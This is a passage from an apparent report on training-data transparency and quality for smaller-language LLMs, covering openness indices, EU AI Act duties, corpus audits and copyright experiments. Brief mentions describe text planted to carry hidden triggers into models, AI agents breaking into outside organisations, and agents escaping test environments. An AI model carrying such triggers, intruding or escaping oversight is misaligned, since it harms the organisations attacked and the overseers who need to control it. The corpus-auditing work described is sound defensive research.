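
Only Llama 2 and the first group of Falcon models met the criterion on languages, and the next entry in each family did not. Llama 3.1 is typical of the entries that nearly met it. Meta described software that recognises 176 languages but did not publish each language's share. None of the fully open entries met the criterion, including BLOOM and the Swiss model Apertus, whose developers built them to be multilingual.

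Meeting the criterion would not necessarily help a smaller language. A developer must give the share of each language that makes up at least 1% of the documents and explain how it labelled them. The web collection that Oepen and colleagues assembled has 30 trillion tokens, so 1% of it is 300 billion tokens. Finnish makes up about 0.24% of the total, Norwegian 0.17% and Basque 0.01%. Shares of documents would differ somewhat from shares of tokens, but hardly by enough to bring any of the three up to 1%. A developer who trained on this collection could therefore meet the criterion without mentioning any of these languages.

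This limit makes sense in a general index, where most readers would have little use for a list of 200 languages. But even if a developer scored perfectly on the most relevant criterion, a Finnish ministry would learn nothing about the Finnish in the training data. The missing information is not hard to produce, since software that sorts documents by language has to label them first.

The two zeros in the table's last row and the single zero in the row above have different consequences. When a fully open developer has not published the mix of languages, anyone can estimate the Danish share by running language-identification software on the corpus. Islam and Zaman treat this as separate from disclosure, because working out an answer from files is not the same as receiving an explicit account. That is fair for their purpose, but a Danish speaker who wants the figure can still estimate it with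 some effort if the corpus is public, and has no way to do so if it is secret.

No entry in this audit earned the point for reporting overlap between training and test data, and neither did any of the 13 companies in the 2025 index. The criterion is strict, since a developer must measure and report the overlap for every capability test whose results it publishes. For Llama 3.1, Meta searched its corpus for eight-token sequences from key benchmarks and published many of the results but not all. So Islam and Zaman warn that their zero scores do not mean developers publish nothing useful about contamination. Partial reports are still likely to favour English, because a developer who checks only the best-known tests has little reason to include a Faroese one.

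### What a point does and does not measure

None of the 41 entries met the criterion on outside access to the training data, even though anyone can download the corpora behind OLMo and several other fully open models. This is probably because the criterion requires the developer to name a financially independent party with direct access, and a developer who has put the corpus on a public website has little reason to name anyone. By contrast, a developer can earn the points for licensed data by stating that it used none, and 13 of the 14 fully open entries received those points.

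These oddities have little effect on the broad contrast between the groups, but they are a reason to read the individual criteria before the totals. All 24 criteria count equally, although the means to rebuild the corpus is more useful to an outsider than the name of the computing provider. Where an entry covered several variants of a model, it earned a point if any one of them met the criterion, so its score may combine disclosures that no single variant made in full. Islam and Zaman also normally included only models with an official technical report. This probably favours better-documented models, so the average across all models may be lower.

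Every audit of documents has a more basic limit, because a false statement earns the same point as a true one. Islam and Zaman did not inspect any corpus, measure contamination or try to repeat a training run. Suppose a developer reports that its corpus is 1.2% Danish, but a third of those documents are really Norwegian. The developer would still earn the full point for languages. An auditor can establish that a developer has made a claim specific enough to test, which is useful, but someone with access to the text must then test it.

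### Open-washing and the European Open Source AI Index

The European Open Source AI Index puts more weight on what developers release. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), the linguists behind it, argue that no single definition of open source fits language models. They compare openness to press freedom, which researchers also have to assess by combining several measures. Their index covers 15 features in three categories: availability (weights, data and code), documentation, and access, which includes licences. Contributors rate each feature open, partial or closed, and the index's database has fields for a link to the evidence and for the reasoning. An earlier survey, *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024), gave one point for open, half a point for partial and none for closed.

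The European Open Source AI Index's list, as generated on 27 August 2026, has more than 120 systems, apparently in order of openness. YuLan-Mini, from a Chinese university, comes first, followed by Apertus, BLOOMZ (a tuned version of BLOOM) and OLMo. Lumo, an assistant from the European internet company Proton, comes last. OLMo also did well in a third ranking. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, put OLMo first, with a score of 89, when it launched its own openness index in December 2025.

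IBM's Granite model earned the record 95 points in the Stanford-based index but ranks below the middle of the European list. The two teams assessed different versions, which may explain some of the difference. A more likely reason is that IBM gave thorough written answers about its model, which a developer can do without publishing the corpus. Those answers are very informative to a buyer who trusts IBM, but there is little to check them against.

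Models for European languages appear throughout the list. Apertus is second and EuroLLM, a multilingual European model, is in the top 20. The Swedish GPT-SW3 is further down, and the Nordic model Viking and the Polish model Bielik are lower still. A project intended to serve a smaller language is therefore not necessarily open. A high rank also does not guarantee that outsiders can trace what a model learned. The Dutch model Fietje is in the top 20, although its developer built it on Microsoft's Phi-2, which failed the check against the Open Source AI Definition. In a composite ranking, openness about the Dutch additions can make up for secrecy about the base model.

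Dingemanse and Liesenfeld use the index to accuse developers of "open-washing", which means advertising a model as open or open source while releasing little beyond the weights, or less. Their standard example is Llama, which Meta markets aggressively as open source although it releases little beyond the weights, which they consider the most inscrutable component. Proton's assistant, Lumo, is a more extreme case. Dingemanse (2025) reports that Proton advertised Lumo's code as fully open source and said that the assistant relied on open-source language models, but did not name them. The site also carries a review concluding that OpenGPT-X, a publicly minded German project, fell short of its own claims about its Teuken models.

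The charge covers two different complaints. One is that a company advertises open code that outsiders cannot find, which is misleading under any definition. The other is that a company calls downloadable weights "open source", which takes the side that the Open Source Initiative rejects in the dispute over definitions described earlier. An index cannot show whether anyone meant to deceive, but it can show how far a release falls short of its label, which matters more to a municipality choosing a model.

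### What the EU AI Act requires

Nearly all the disclosure so far has been voluntary. The EU AI Act makes some of it compulsory for providers of general-purpose AI models, a category that includes most large language models. A provider has four main duties:

- It must keep technical documentation about the model, its training and its testing, and give it to the authorities on request.
- It must give companies that build on the model the information they need to use it properly.
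- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs from text and data mining.
- It must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Only the last of these guarantees the public any information about the corpus. The technical documentation goes to regulators, in particular the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. This disclosure to regulators is a limited form of the confidential inspection that some critics of openness prefer. Wan and colleagues conclude that the Act requires little public transparency from developers.

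The Act exempts providers from the first two duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. Every provider must still have a copyright policy and a public summary, as the Greek copyright office, OPI, points out.

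A developer can qualify for this exemption without publishing any training text. The exemption gives the label "open source" legal value, so companies have a reason to apply it loosely. It also creates a problem for smaller languages, because a regulator can demand the technical documentation of a closed model, but the provider of an exempt open-weight model need not have prepared any. If the corpus is also secret, outsiders have little more than the weights and the public summary to examine.

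The AI Office has issued a template for the summary, organised mainly by data source. It distinguishes public datasets, web crawling, licensed data, data from the provider's users and synthetic text (text written by other models). Wan and colleagues aligned their own indicators with these categories. For text that the provider crawled itself, the template requires a list of the top tenth of internet domains by volume of content, with a lighter rule for small companies.

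A Danish reader could search that list for newspapers, ministries or discussion forums. Finding one would prove that the provider had used it, which most developers have not volunteered. A site's absence would prove very little, since the site might be among the other nine tenths or in a public dataset that the summary mentions only by name. A provider may describe the languages in its corpus but need not say how much text is in each. The summary is therefore much more useful to a publisher who suspects that a company has used its work than to someone asking how much Danish a model was trained on, or how good that Danish was.

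The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models put on the market from that date, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. The later deadline applies to most of the models in Islam and Zaman's audit. The AI Office could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, but it can now impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of annual turnover.

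The EU amended the Act shortly before that date through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later and widened the AI Office's role in enforcement, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, as the National Law Review notes.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Training data does not seem to have been the priority. Before enforcement began, Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, reported that the Office was likely to start with safety and security. In October the Commission's Henna Virkkunen said that it had asked about security, external evaluation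 and the monitoring of how people use models (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, citing Euronews). The requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had broken into outside organisations. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, notes criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

Wan and colleagues expect the compulsory summaries to raise training-data scores in their index from the 2026 edition onwards. The size of the increase may depend on whether the AI Office has time to reject summaries that are too vague, since it must also worry about agents escaping from test environments.

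## What inspections of training text have found

People who read parts of a training corpus often find that much of the text labelled as a small language is in another language or was not written by a person. Software sorts the text, and the development team may include nobody who speaks the language, so the developers may not know about these problems and even an honest description of the corpus can be wrong.

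### A hundred lines per language

Auditors still use the method that Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Quality at a Glance*. The team recruited 51 volunteers and took 100 random lines from each of 205 language-specific corpora in five public collections of web text. One volunteer read each line and marked it as usable, in the wrong language or not language at all. In the three collections that pair sentences with translations, volunteers also marked wrong translations. The team focused on the smallest corpora and on languages that a volunteer could read.

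Of the 205 samples, 15 had no usable lines, and in 87 fewer than half the lines were usable. Averages had hidden the problem, because most of mC4 is in a few large languages whose text is nearly perfect. The usable share of mC4's lines is 93% if languages are weighted by size, but 72% if every language counts equally.

African languages such as Lingala, Somali and Wolof fared worst, along with European minority languages closely related to a larger language, such as North Frisian, Neapolitan and Silesian. Corpora in an unusual script, such as Urdu or Japanese in Latin letters, were also very poor. Much of the text labelled Shona in mC4 was Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labelled Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana.

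Volunteers who did not know a language used dictionaries and web searches to judge whether lines were usable. On a subset of one collection, they agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time. Reading a sample took between two minutes and two hours, so the developers could have found the worst problems before they released anything.

### Newer web corpora

Oepen and colleagues had native or fluent speakers of 23 languages read random documents from HPLT 3.0, the 30-trillion-token collection described earlier. They read an average of 348 documents per language. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the percentage of documents with each defect. "Unnatural" text includes keyword lists, boilerplate and very obvious machine translation, and "clutter" includes leftover menus and truncated sentences.

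| Language | Wrong language | Unnatural | Clutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnian | 66–75 | 3–8 | 52–62 |
| Asturian | 19–31 | 2–8 | 2–9 |
| Croatian | 6–12 | 7–14 | 42–52 |
| Yoruba | 4–11 | 0–5 | 7–16 |
| Norwegian Bokmål | 0–3 | 2–7 | 12–20 |
| Slovak | 0–2 | 4–9 | 11–19 |
| Czech | 0–1 | 24–30 | 4–7 |
| Finnish | 0 | 7–11 | 15–20 |
| English | 0–1 | 0–5 | 29–43 |

English has more clutter than Finnish or Slovak, so clutter is not a special problem of smaller languages. Text in the wrong language is a special problem, but only for some smaller languages. The column for unnatural text is the least reliable, since one Czech reader marked 34% of documents as unnatural and another marked 1%.

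Signoroni and Rychlý (2026) examined text corpora in Lombard, which about 3.5 million people speak in northern Italy and southern Switzerland, in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (a Lombard proverb close in meaning to "garbage in, garbage out"). A native speaker read 100 examples from each available corpus. In HPLT 3.0, 12 were usable, and most of the rest were in other languages, including Romansh, Ladin and Piedmontese. With a sample this small, the true usable share could be anywhere from about 7% to 20%, which is low even at the upper end. Another collection lists 8.7 million Lombard-English sentence pairs, but 99 of the 100 sampled were unusable. Kreutzer and colleagues call it "representation washing" when a long list of languages gives an impression of progress that the text does not justify.

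### How a 1% error swamps a small language

Language identification software uses words and letter sequences to label text with its most likely language. It makes few mistakes, but if it mislabels a small share of the text in a very large language as a small language, that can be much more text than the small language has in total.

Suppose a crawl contains 10 million Italian pages and 20,000 Lombard ones, and language-identification software labels 1% of the Italian pages and 95% of the Lombard pages as Lombard. The Lombard corpus then receives 100,000 Italian pages and 19,000 Lombard ones, so only 16% of it is Lombard. The Italian corpus loses only 1% of its pages.

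A standard test would not reveal this problem, because it normally has similar numbers of sentences in each language. With 1,000 in each, the software would label 950 Lombard sentences and 10 Italian ones as Lombard, and 99% of those labels would be right. To produce a corpus that was 90% Lombard from the crawl, it could mislabel only about one Italian page in 4,700 as Lombard. If the crawl had 10 million pages in each language, the original 1% error rate would hardly affect the corpus.

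*OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 experiment by Caswell and colleagues in which a language identifier had a median score of 98% on test data. When the team applied it to web crawls and checked the results by hand, the median share of text in the right language was 5%. *FineWeb2* reports that text from a larger neighbouring language sometimes makes up more than 90% of a small language's corpus. In about a third of some 1,900 languages, more than 10% of the documents contained none of the words typical of that language. The developers removed such documents from the affected corpora unless the web address suggested that they belonged there.

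An identifier can also fail because it has no label for a language, or lacks examples of it in one alphabet. The identifier behind HPLT 3.0 was trained on Serbian only in Cyrillic, so it labelled Serbian in Latin letters as Bosnian or Croatian. This accounts for most of the Bosnian row in the table. The identifier also had no label for Francoprovençal and labelled some of it as Ligurian, which became what Fedorova and colleagues call a "trash bin" for text that belonged nowhere else.

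### Danish and Norwegian

Danish and Norwegian Bokmål, the more common of the two written forms of Norwegian, are so similar that some sentences are correct in both. In *Multi-label Scandinavian Language Identification (SLIDE)*, Fedorova, Frydenberg and colleagues (2025) checked a test set covering Danish, Swedish and both forms of Norwegian. About 5% of the sentences were valid in more than one of the four, rising to 16% of those with fewer than six words. One Danish sentence differed from the Norwegian only by a comma.

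In *The Danish Gigaword Corpus*, Derczynski, Ciosici and colleagues complained of large amounts of non-Danish text in the Danish part of Common Crawl. They attributed it partly to this confusion but gave no rate. In tests on noisy Wikipedia sentences, the language identifier OpenLID-v3 wrongly labelled 1.2% of the sentences in other languages as Danish, and GlotLID, which FineWeb2 uses, wrongly labelled 0.6%. On the SLIDE test, where only about a tenth of the sentences were Danish, nearly a fifth of those that each identifier labelled as Danish were not marked as Danish by the human annotators. These error rates are for single sentences. Whole pages offer more clues, and Norwegian is not vastly larger than Danish, so a Danish corpus should be much less affected than a Lombard one.

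Bokmål documents in HPLT 3.0 seem to be labelled correctly. Readers marked five of 402 as another language, but on a second check all five were mainly Bokmål, some of it apparently by foreign writers.

One remedy is to keep a document only if two language identifiers agree. On the Wikipedia sentences, this cut the share wrongly labelled as Danish to 0.3%, but lost a little more real Danish. On a set of Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian tweets, the two identifiers never agreed on the right language, so the rule would have discarded everything. The HPLT consortium used the agreement rule for its next release. A language with little text can't easily spare the documents such a filter removes, and its speakers need access to the discarded documents as well as the corpus to see what they have lost.

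### Machine-translated pages and content farms

Website owners can have software translate their pages into dozens of languages at almost no cost. Such pages are a small share of the English web but a large part of the Yiddish web. In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) examined the roughly 144,000 pages that mC4 labels as Yiddish. They looked for web addresses that showed a page was one of many automatic translations, ran another language identifier and assessed hundreds of sites by hand. They traced only 42.2% of the pages to known Yiddish sources. At least 29.8% were machine translations, and 21.9% were in Hebrew, which shares an alphabet with Yiddish. The remaining 6% or so were fragments, mixed pages and small sources that the team had not catalogued.

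Language identification doesn't filter out this kind of text, because a machine translation into Yiddish is still in some form of Yiddish. Removing duplicates doesn't always help either, as a study of Slovak text shows. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) had an AI agent search the 26.5 million Slovak documents in FineWeb2 for systematic faults. A native speaker then judged samples without knowing why the team had picked them. The largest find was a content farm, a network of machine-generated pages. Its 1.4 million documents made up 5.3% of the total and, because the pages were long, 12.3% of the words. In one crawl from 2023, it supplied 38.7% of the Slovak documents.

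No two of the farm's pages were similar enough for the software to treat them as duplicates, and the language identifier classified them as Slovak with near certainty. Even with stricter thresholds, 87% of the farm would have passed. The speaker judged 14 of 19 sampled pages defective, which is compatible with a true rate between 51% and 88%.

Czech text was a smaller problem. The agent's two rules for finding it selected 0.12% and 0.17% of the corpus, and the speaker found defects in about half of one sample and four fifths of the other. The selected shares are low partly because Slovak has plenty of text of its own. They include only the text the rules caught, so they don't estimate how much Czech the whole corpus contains.

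The agent took another group of sites for a machine-translation farm, but the speaker found only one defective page in 14, about the same rate as in a random sample. Readable translations did not count as defects, so the pages may still have been machine-translated. The result shows why a speaker of the language has to check what software reports.

Each run of the agent cost less than three dollars. The same AI model also found the farm when Šuppa and colleagues just showed it 300 random documents, so access to the text mattered more than sophisticated tools. The team published its tests and a way to list the documents to remove, so anyone who trains on the corpus can leave the farm out.

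### Small Wikipedias and old books

Developers often treat Wikipedia as high-quality text. In some languages, volunteers have used programs to generate thousands of short articles by filling in a template from a database. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that such programs wrote 99% of the articles in Cebuano and 90% in Waray, both languages of the Philippines, and 68% in Swedish. When the team ran standard cleaning software on every Wikipedia except the English one, the software removed 29% of all articles. It removed 80% of the Cebuano articles, 47% of the Swedish and 35% of the Dutch as near-duplicates. Almost 60% of the Yoruba articles were exact copies of others, and many of these contained only the word for "reference".

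Size is therefore a poor guide to quality, and cleaning removed almost nothing from some very small editions. The templates also end up in any corpus that includes Wikipedia. In CulturaX, a multilingual web collection, Signoroni and Rychlý found that 93% of their Lombard sample was boilerplate, nearly all of it from automatic articles about towns and stations. Almost all of this boilerplate was in Eastern Lombard spelling, which hardly appears in the usable text of any corpus, so a count of documents would wrongly suggest that Eastern Lombard was well covered. In FineWeb2, Bible and Wikipedia sites supply more than half the documents in 70% of the combinations of language and script.

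Old books are an alternative source of text, especially since many are out of copyright. Scanning software has to recognise each letter from an image, and it makes errors when type is worn, letter shapes are unfamiliar or words are split across lines. A model trained on the resulting text may learn words that never existed. Katz and colleagues built a Yiddish corpus to replace mC4, and 723 million of its 915 million words come from scans made with software developed for printed Yiddish. Audits of web crawls don't measure scanning errors, because most web pages were never on paper. To measure them, an outsider needs the page images as well as the text.

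### Personal data, memorised passages and pirated books

Some harms are hard to confirm from a model's behaviour alone. If a chatbot produces a plausible name and telephone number, searching the training corpus can show whether it learned them from a real page or made them up.

Corpus developers normally remove some personal data automatically. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), the documentation of a model trained partly on FineWeb2, the FineWeb2 software masks email and IP addresses, but names and telephone numbers may remain, and people can ask for their data to be removed. Email masking worked well in Slovak. Šuppa and colleagues found placeholders in 3.74% of sampled documents and an unmasked address in 0.009%. If the latter rate holds for the whole Slovak corpus, roughly 2,400 documents still contain an email address. Names are a harder problem, particularly in a small language community,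 where a first name, a village and an occupation may be enough to identify someone.

Publishing a corpus can itself expose people. Katz and colleagues removed user names and dates from Yiddish forum posts and shuffled the text before training. The Danish Gigaword team released social media posts only as identification numbers, with code for downloading the posts again, so a post disappears from the corpus if its author deletes it. This protects the people who wrote the posts but, like opt-outs, makes the corpus harder to reproduce.

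Models can also repeat passages from their training text word for word. Islam and Zaman cite Carlini and colleagues (2021), who recovered training examples from a model's output, some containing personal information, and Lee and colleagues (2022), who found that removing duplicates makes such repetition less common. However, the FineWeb2 team got better models by repeating certain documents up to ten times, chosen according to how many copies the crawl had contained. Testers can show that a model recites a passage, but they need the corpus to count how often the passage appeared in training.

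A model that recites a page of a Danish novel has evidently learned from that page, but the text could have come from a pirate site, a licensed e-book or a long quotation in a review. The corpus would show which if it includes a record of sources. However, a developer who knowingly used pirated books has a reason not to publish the corpus, so inspections of public text will tend to miss the worst cases. A court could find out the source by ordering the developer to hand over its list of files, without making the text public.

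### Text planted to influence models

Anyone who can get text into a corpus can try to influence the models trained on it, either by spreading a political claim across many pages or by hiding a trigger that changes a model's behaviour. The triggers that Godey and colleagues planted, described earlier, show why testers with only the weights could easily miss such attempts. Testers who also have the corpus can look for sites that appear suddenly or for an unusual phrase repeated across many unrelated pages.

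None of the audits described here was designed to find planted text, so they provide no direct evidence of it in any smaller language and no estimate of how common it is. They do show how easily it could get in. The Slovak content farm looks like ordinary spam, but its pages passed the filters and made up more than a third of one crawl's Slovak documents. A propagandist writing in Slovak would need far fewer pages than one writing in English to reach the same share of their language's documents. Publishing a corpus helps defenders search for such pages, but it also lets attackers see what passes the filters, which adds to the risk that Google gave as a reason for secrecy.

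### Whether bad text makes a bad model

A defect in a corpus may not harm a model. Kreutzer and colleagues found that a translation model's performance in 21 languages had a correlation of 0.44 with the quality of the text, 0.66 with the amount of text, and 0.73 with the estimated number of good sentences. This suggests that quality matters, but languages with better text differ in many other ways too.

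Tatariya and colleagues tested the question more directly. They trained small models in 50 languages, once on the raw Wikipedia and once on the cleaned version, and had them sort texts by topic. For most languages, the scores differed by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the duplicates and templates removed in cleaning had neither helped nor hurt much. Cebuano scores improved by 12% with cleaning. Scores for Acehnese, an Indonesian language with only 13,000 articles, fell by 0.12, apparently because too little text remained. When the team instead adapted an existing multilingual model to Acehnese, cleaning raised the score by 0.08. Because these models classify text and do not write it, the experiment does not show whether a chatbot trained on the raw text would start to sound like a template.

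Training on machine-translated text is not always harmful. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which presents a machine-translated training corpus in 36 languages, cites studies of Basque and Indian languages in which models trained on translations could compete with models trained on native text in standard tests of understanding. Such tests may not detect awkward writing. Katz and colleagues report that their model, which they trained on books, forums and news, writes more natural Yiddish than general multilingual models, whose Yiddish often sounds like German or a translation. But their model also had intensive extra training in Yiddish, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from text quality. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models on different text.

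## Experiments with openly licensed and copyrighted training text

Several teams have trained similar models on different text and compared the results. A developer who wants to publish a training corpus has to leave out most newspapers and recent books, and these experiments help to show how much this affects the model's quality. If the model is much worse without them, speakers of a smaller language may have to choose between text they can inspect and a model that writes their language well.

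### Norway's Mímir experiment

The most thorough experiment in a smaller language began after Norwegian rights holders asked their government, in November 2023, to compensate them for the use of their works in training AI. The government told the National Library to find out how much those works contribute to AI models. According to the National Library of Norway's *The Mímir Project* (2024), the library and two universities had six months to gather the text, train and test the models, and write a report.

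The project compared two corpora, called "base" and "extended" in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024). The base corpus has 40 billion words and excludes the books and newspapers that publishers control. The extended corpus has 82 billion words and includes them.

The consortium trained 17 models, each with 7 billion weights. For each of the two corpora, it trained one model from scratch and another starting from Mistral 7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. It then took nine copies of the base model it had trained from scratch and trained each further on a different part of the restricted text, such as newspapers or fiction. Finally, it tuned the first four models on nearly 5,000 instructions to produce the last four.

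The team ran each model on 28 tests, grouped into nine skills such as translation, reading comprehension and Norwegian grammar. A model's total is the sum of its nine skill scores, each out of 100. The table gives the totals for some of the models.

| Model | Total score | Difference from base |
|---|---|---|
| Base, from scratch | 413.98 | – |
| Extended, from scratch | 441.83 | +6.73% |
| Base, then non-fiction and newspapers | 440.97 | +6.52% |
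| Base, then newspapers | 440.35 | +6.37% |
| Base, then all restricted books | 427.30 | +3.22% |
| Base, then translated books | 409.54 | −1.07% |
| Base, then fiction | 408.20 | −1.40% |
| Mistral 7B, unchanged | 448.01 | +8.22% |
| Mistral 7B, then base | 480.28 | +16.02% |
| Mistral 7B, then extended | 482.98 | +16.67% |

The restricted text helped the models trained from scratch, but unevenly. About 25 of the extended model's 28 extra points came from summarisation, judging whether a review is positive, and Norwegian language (idioms, commas and correcting grammar). World knowledge rose by only 2.3 points, and translation fell slightly. Newspapers raised the Norwegian language score from 38 to 58 but hardly changed the world knowledge score.

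Further training on fiction made the model's output more varied but gave it the lowest score for Norwegian language among the nine further-trained models. The National Library of Norway calls this the "Jon Fosse paradox", after the Nobel laureate, whose novels contain very few full stops. The library also acknowledges that the project lacked good tests of creative writing, so the result is weak evidence that novels are worthless as training text. The paper describes fiction as the only addition that lowered the total score, but in its detailed results, the model trained on translated books also scored below the base model.

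### What else differed between the Norwegian models

The base corpus is not openly licensed, since about 28 of its 40 billion words come from the web collections CulturaX and HPLT. Mímir therefore measured the effect of adding publishers' text to a corpus that already contained a great deal of copyrighted text. A developer who used only openly licensed Norwegian text would have had to give up most of the base corpus too, and the experiment can't show how much that would hurt a model's performance.

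The extended corpus is also larger and more varied. Only about 27 billion of the 42 billion added words are from restricted books and newspapers. The other 15 billion are mostly from web pages, computer code and Wikipedia articles, which the team added to keep the proportions of the languages constant. Both models trained for the same number of steps, about three passes through the base corpus and two through the extended one, so the extended model's training had less repetition. The reduced repetition may account for some of the model's 6.73% gain, but the team had no third corpus with 42 billion extra words of unrestricted text to measure how much.

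Each of the nine further-trained models added only restricted text, which seems to avoid this problem, but each also trained for 10,000 more steps than the base model, an increase of about 16%. None of the 17 models was a base model trained for 10,000 more steps on its own corpus, so the nine models' gains over base combine the effects of new text and more training. Comparing the nine with each other is safer, but the team repeated the smallest collections, such as fiction, more than five times to fill the 10,000 steps, and went through the newspapers only about twice. Fiction may have done badly partly because the model saw the same novels too often.

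The scoring adds some uncertainty. For each test, the team tried up to four different numbers of worked examples and four to six prompt wordings, then counted each model's best result. This treats all the models alike, but it rewards lucky combinations and hides how much a model's performance depends on the wording. A municipality that deploys a model has to choose one prompt without knowing the answers in advance. The total score also combines different kinds of measures, so a point for punctuation is not obviously worth the same as a point for reading comprehension.

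The three institutions used different processors, which could have caused differences in results that seemed to come from the corpora. The newspaper model, for example, ran on Google's chips and the fiction model on AMD's. To test for a hardware effect, each institution trained a control model with 1.5 billion weights on the base corpus, using identical settings. The final losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, differed by less than 0.05, so a large hardware effect is unlikely. But the control models were much smaller than the models being studied, and the team compared their losses, not their test scores. The team also didn't train any of the 17 models twice to measure how much scores vary by chance.

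Outsiders cannot easily repeat the experiment to settle these questions. The consortium intended the extended models only for the study, not for release. It planned to publish the base corpus and models, but after seeing the results, some rights holders demanded a new interpretation of the agreements under which the library held their newspapers. The team removed about a billion words of newspaper text, trained new models on the rest and released those. The new models performed about as well as the originals.

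### Starting from Mistral

When the team started from Mistral 7B, the restricted text made almost no difference. The total rose by 0.6%, from 480.28 to 482.98, and the team did not test whether this difference was statistically significant. The model without the restricted text did slightly better on sentiment, world knowledge and Norwegian language.

de la Rosa and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that quantity matters more than quality or licence. A model that starts from Mistral has already learned from a huge amount of text, so even good new text adds little. The other is that the restricted text is valuable, but that Mistral had trained on similar material before the project began. These explanations have opposite implications for a Norwegian publisher. Under the first, its archive is worth little to such a model. Under the second, the archive may be worth a lot, and Mistral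 may already have used some of it.

Nobody outside Mistral can tell which is right, because the company has not disclosed its training data. With a fully open base model, the team could have searched the corpus for Norwegian newspapers. The paper describes the lack of such a model, for example OLMo, as a notable flaw in the design. This is one of the clearest cases of a closed corpus preventing people from answering a public policy question, even though the weights were free to download.

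The table also shows how much a project gains by starting from an existing model. Mistral 7B, without any Norwegian training from the project, scored higher than the extended model that the consortium trained from scratch. It was far better at world knowledge, though much worse at summarising and at Norwegian grammar. Continuing its training on the base corpus gave a score 66 points higher than training on that corpus from scratch, over twice the gain from adding the restricted text. A public project that starts from an open-weight model can truthfully say that it added no publishers' text, but much of the model's ability then comes from its original training corpus, which nobody can say is free of such text.

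Instruction tuning also narrowed the gap. Among the models trained from scratch, extended's lead over base fell from 28 points to 13. Among the tuned models that started from Mistral, the lead was only 0.53 points (503.89 against 503.36).

### Swedish newspapers, and what to mix with them

A newer experiment suggests that newspaper text is not good training material by itself. In *Reading the News*, Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026) continued the pretraining of Ministral 3, a family of open-weight models also from Mistral, on 8.5 billion tokens of articles from the Swedish publisher Bonnier News. They tested the resulting models on six newsroom tasks, such as writing headlines, summarising and answering quiz questions.

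Further training on news alone lowered the average score of a model with 3 billion weights from 39.73 to 36.98. The team then added text from Common Corpus, a large openly licensed collection. A mixture of 70% news and 10% each of code, English and general Swedish raised the score to 41.48. All of these models trained for the same number of steps, so the higher-scoring one was trained on less news. News alone probably lowered the score because training on one narrow kind of text makes a model lose some of its earlier abilities. One of the other mixtures, with English and Swedish but no code, scored below the original model, which suggests that differences of a point or so may be noise.

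General Swedish text helped most with the quiz. The team attributes this to sources like Wikipedia, which contain detailed facts that newspapers tend to leave out. Copyrighted and openly licensed text complemented each other here.

The effect also depended on the test. With a larger model of 8 billion weights, the best training method raised the score on questions about Sweden from 20.62 to 42.24. The same model's score on EuroEval, a general benchmark with a Swedish section, fell slightly, from 58.73 to 57.39. When the team adjusted all the weights instead of a small added set, the EuroEval score fell to 45.86. On EuroEval alone, training on the newspapers would have appeared harmful. The team didn't train a model on openly licensed Swedish alone, so the study can't show how much of the gain depended on the publisher's text.

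### The data compliance gap

A milder restriction than using only openly licensed text is to leave out websites whose owners have told AI companies not to crawl them. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) define the "data compliance gap" as the difference in performance between a model trained on a whole corpus and an otherwise identical model trained only on the permitted pages.

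The team started from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages in English. They dropped every page from sites that, in January 2025, blocked at least one of a list of AI crawlers in robots.txt, the file that specifies what crawlers may copy. This removed 8% of the tokens. They then trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of each version.

Across ten standard tests, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5 and the compliant one 42.8. Without one of those tests, the compliant model would have trailed by 0.3, which suggests there was no measurable gap. The team then removed text from 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out, and the average was still 42.6.

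The compliant model was worse at answering questions about facts from tables and lists, and at spotting deliberately falsified facts. It also showed a gap in medical knowledge. In a longer run of 1.7 trillion tokens, the team added pages from nine blocked medical sites, including WebMD and BioMed Central, back into the final stage of training. The score on questions about biomedical research rose from 61.4 to 63.0, and the score on a set of health and science claims rose from 44.5 to 46.9. These gains are small, and in a shorter run the biomedical research score did not rise.

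The compliant model also repeated less New York Times text word for word. But it scored lower on factual questions about the articles, with 27.5% against the other model's 28.9%. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, since each question had four possible answers.

This experiment concerns opt-outs, not open licences, and the remaining 92% of the corpus is still mostly web text that nobody has licensed for reuse. Some of the blocked text also remained because other sites had copied it, so the share of documents with a long passage in common with the New York Times fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%. Fan and colleagues think that such copies, along with many small publishers, made up for the missing news. English has plenty of both, but if the main Danish newspapers opted out, far fewer other Danish sources would contain the same facts.

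### The Common Pile and the Comma models

A stricter test is to train only on public domain and openly licensed text. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of it for *The Common Pile v0.1* from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, government documents, old books, forums and code. They rejected sources when they could not be confident that the copyright holder had granted the licence, because people often repost other people's work under a free licence. They also excluded text written by language models, since it is unclear whether anyone can freely license the output of a model trained on unlicensed text. Before training, they filtered out almost all non-English text.

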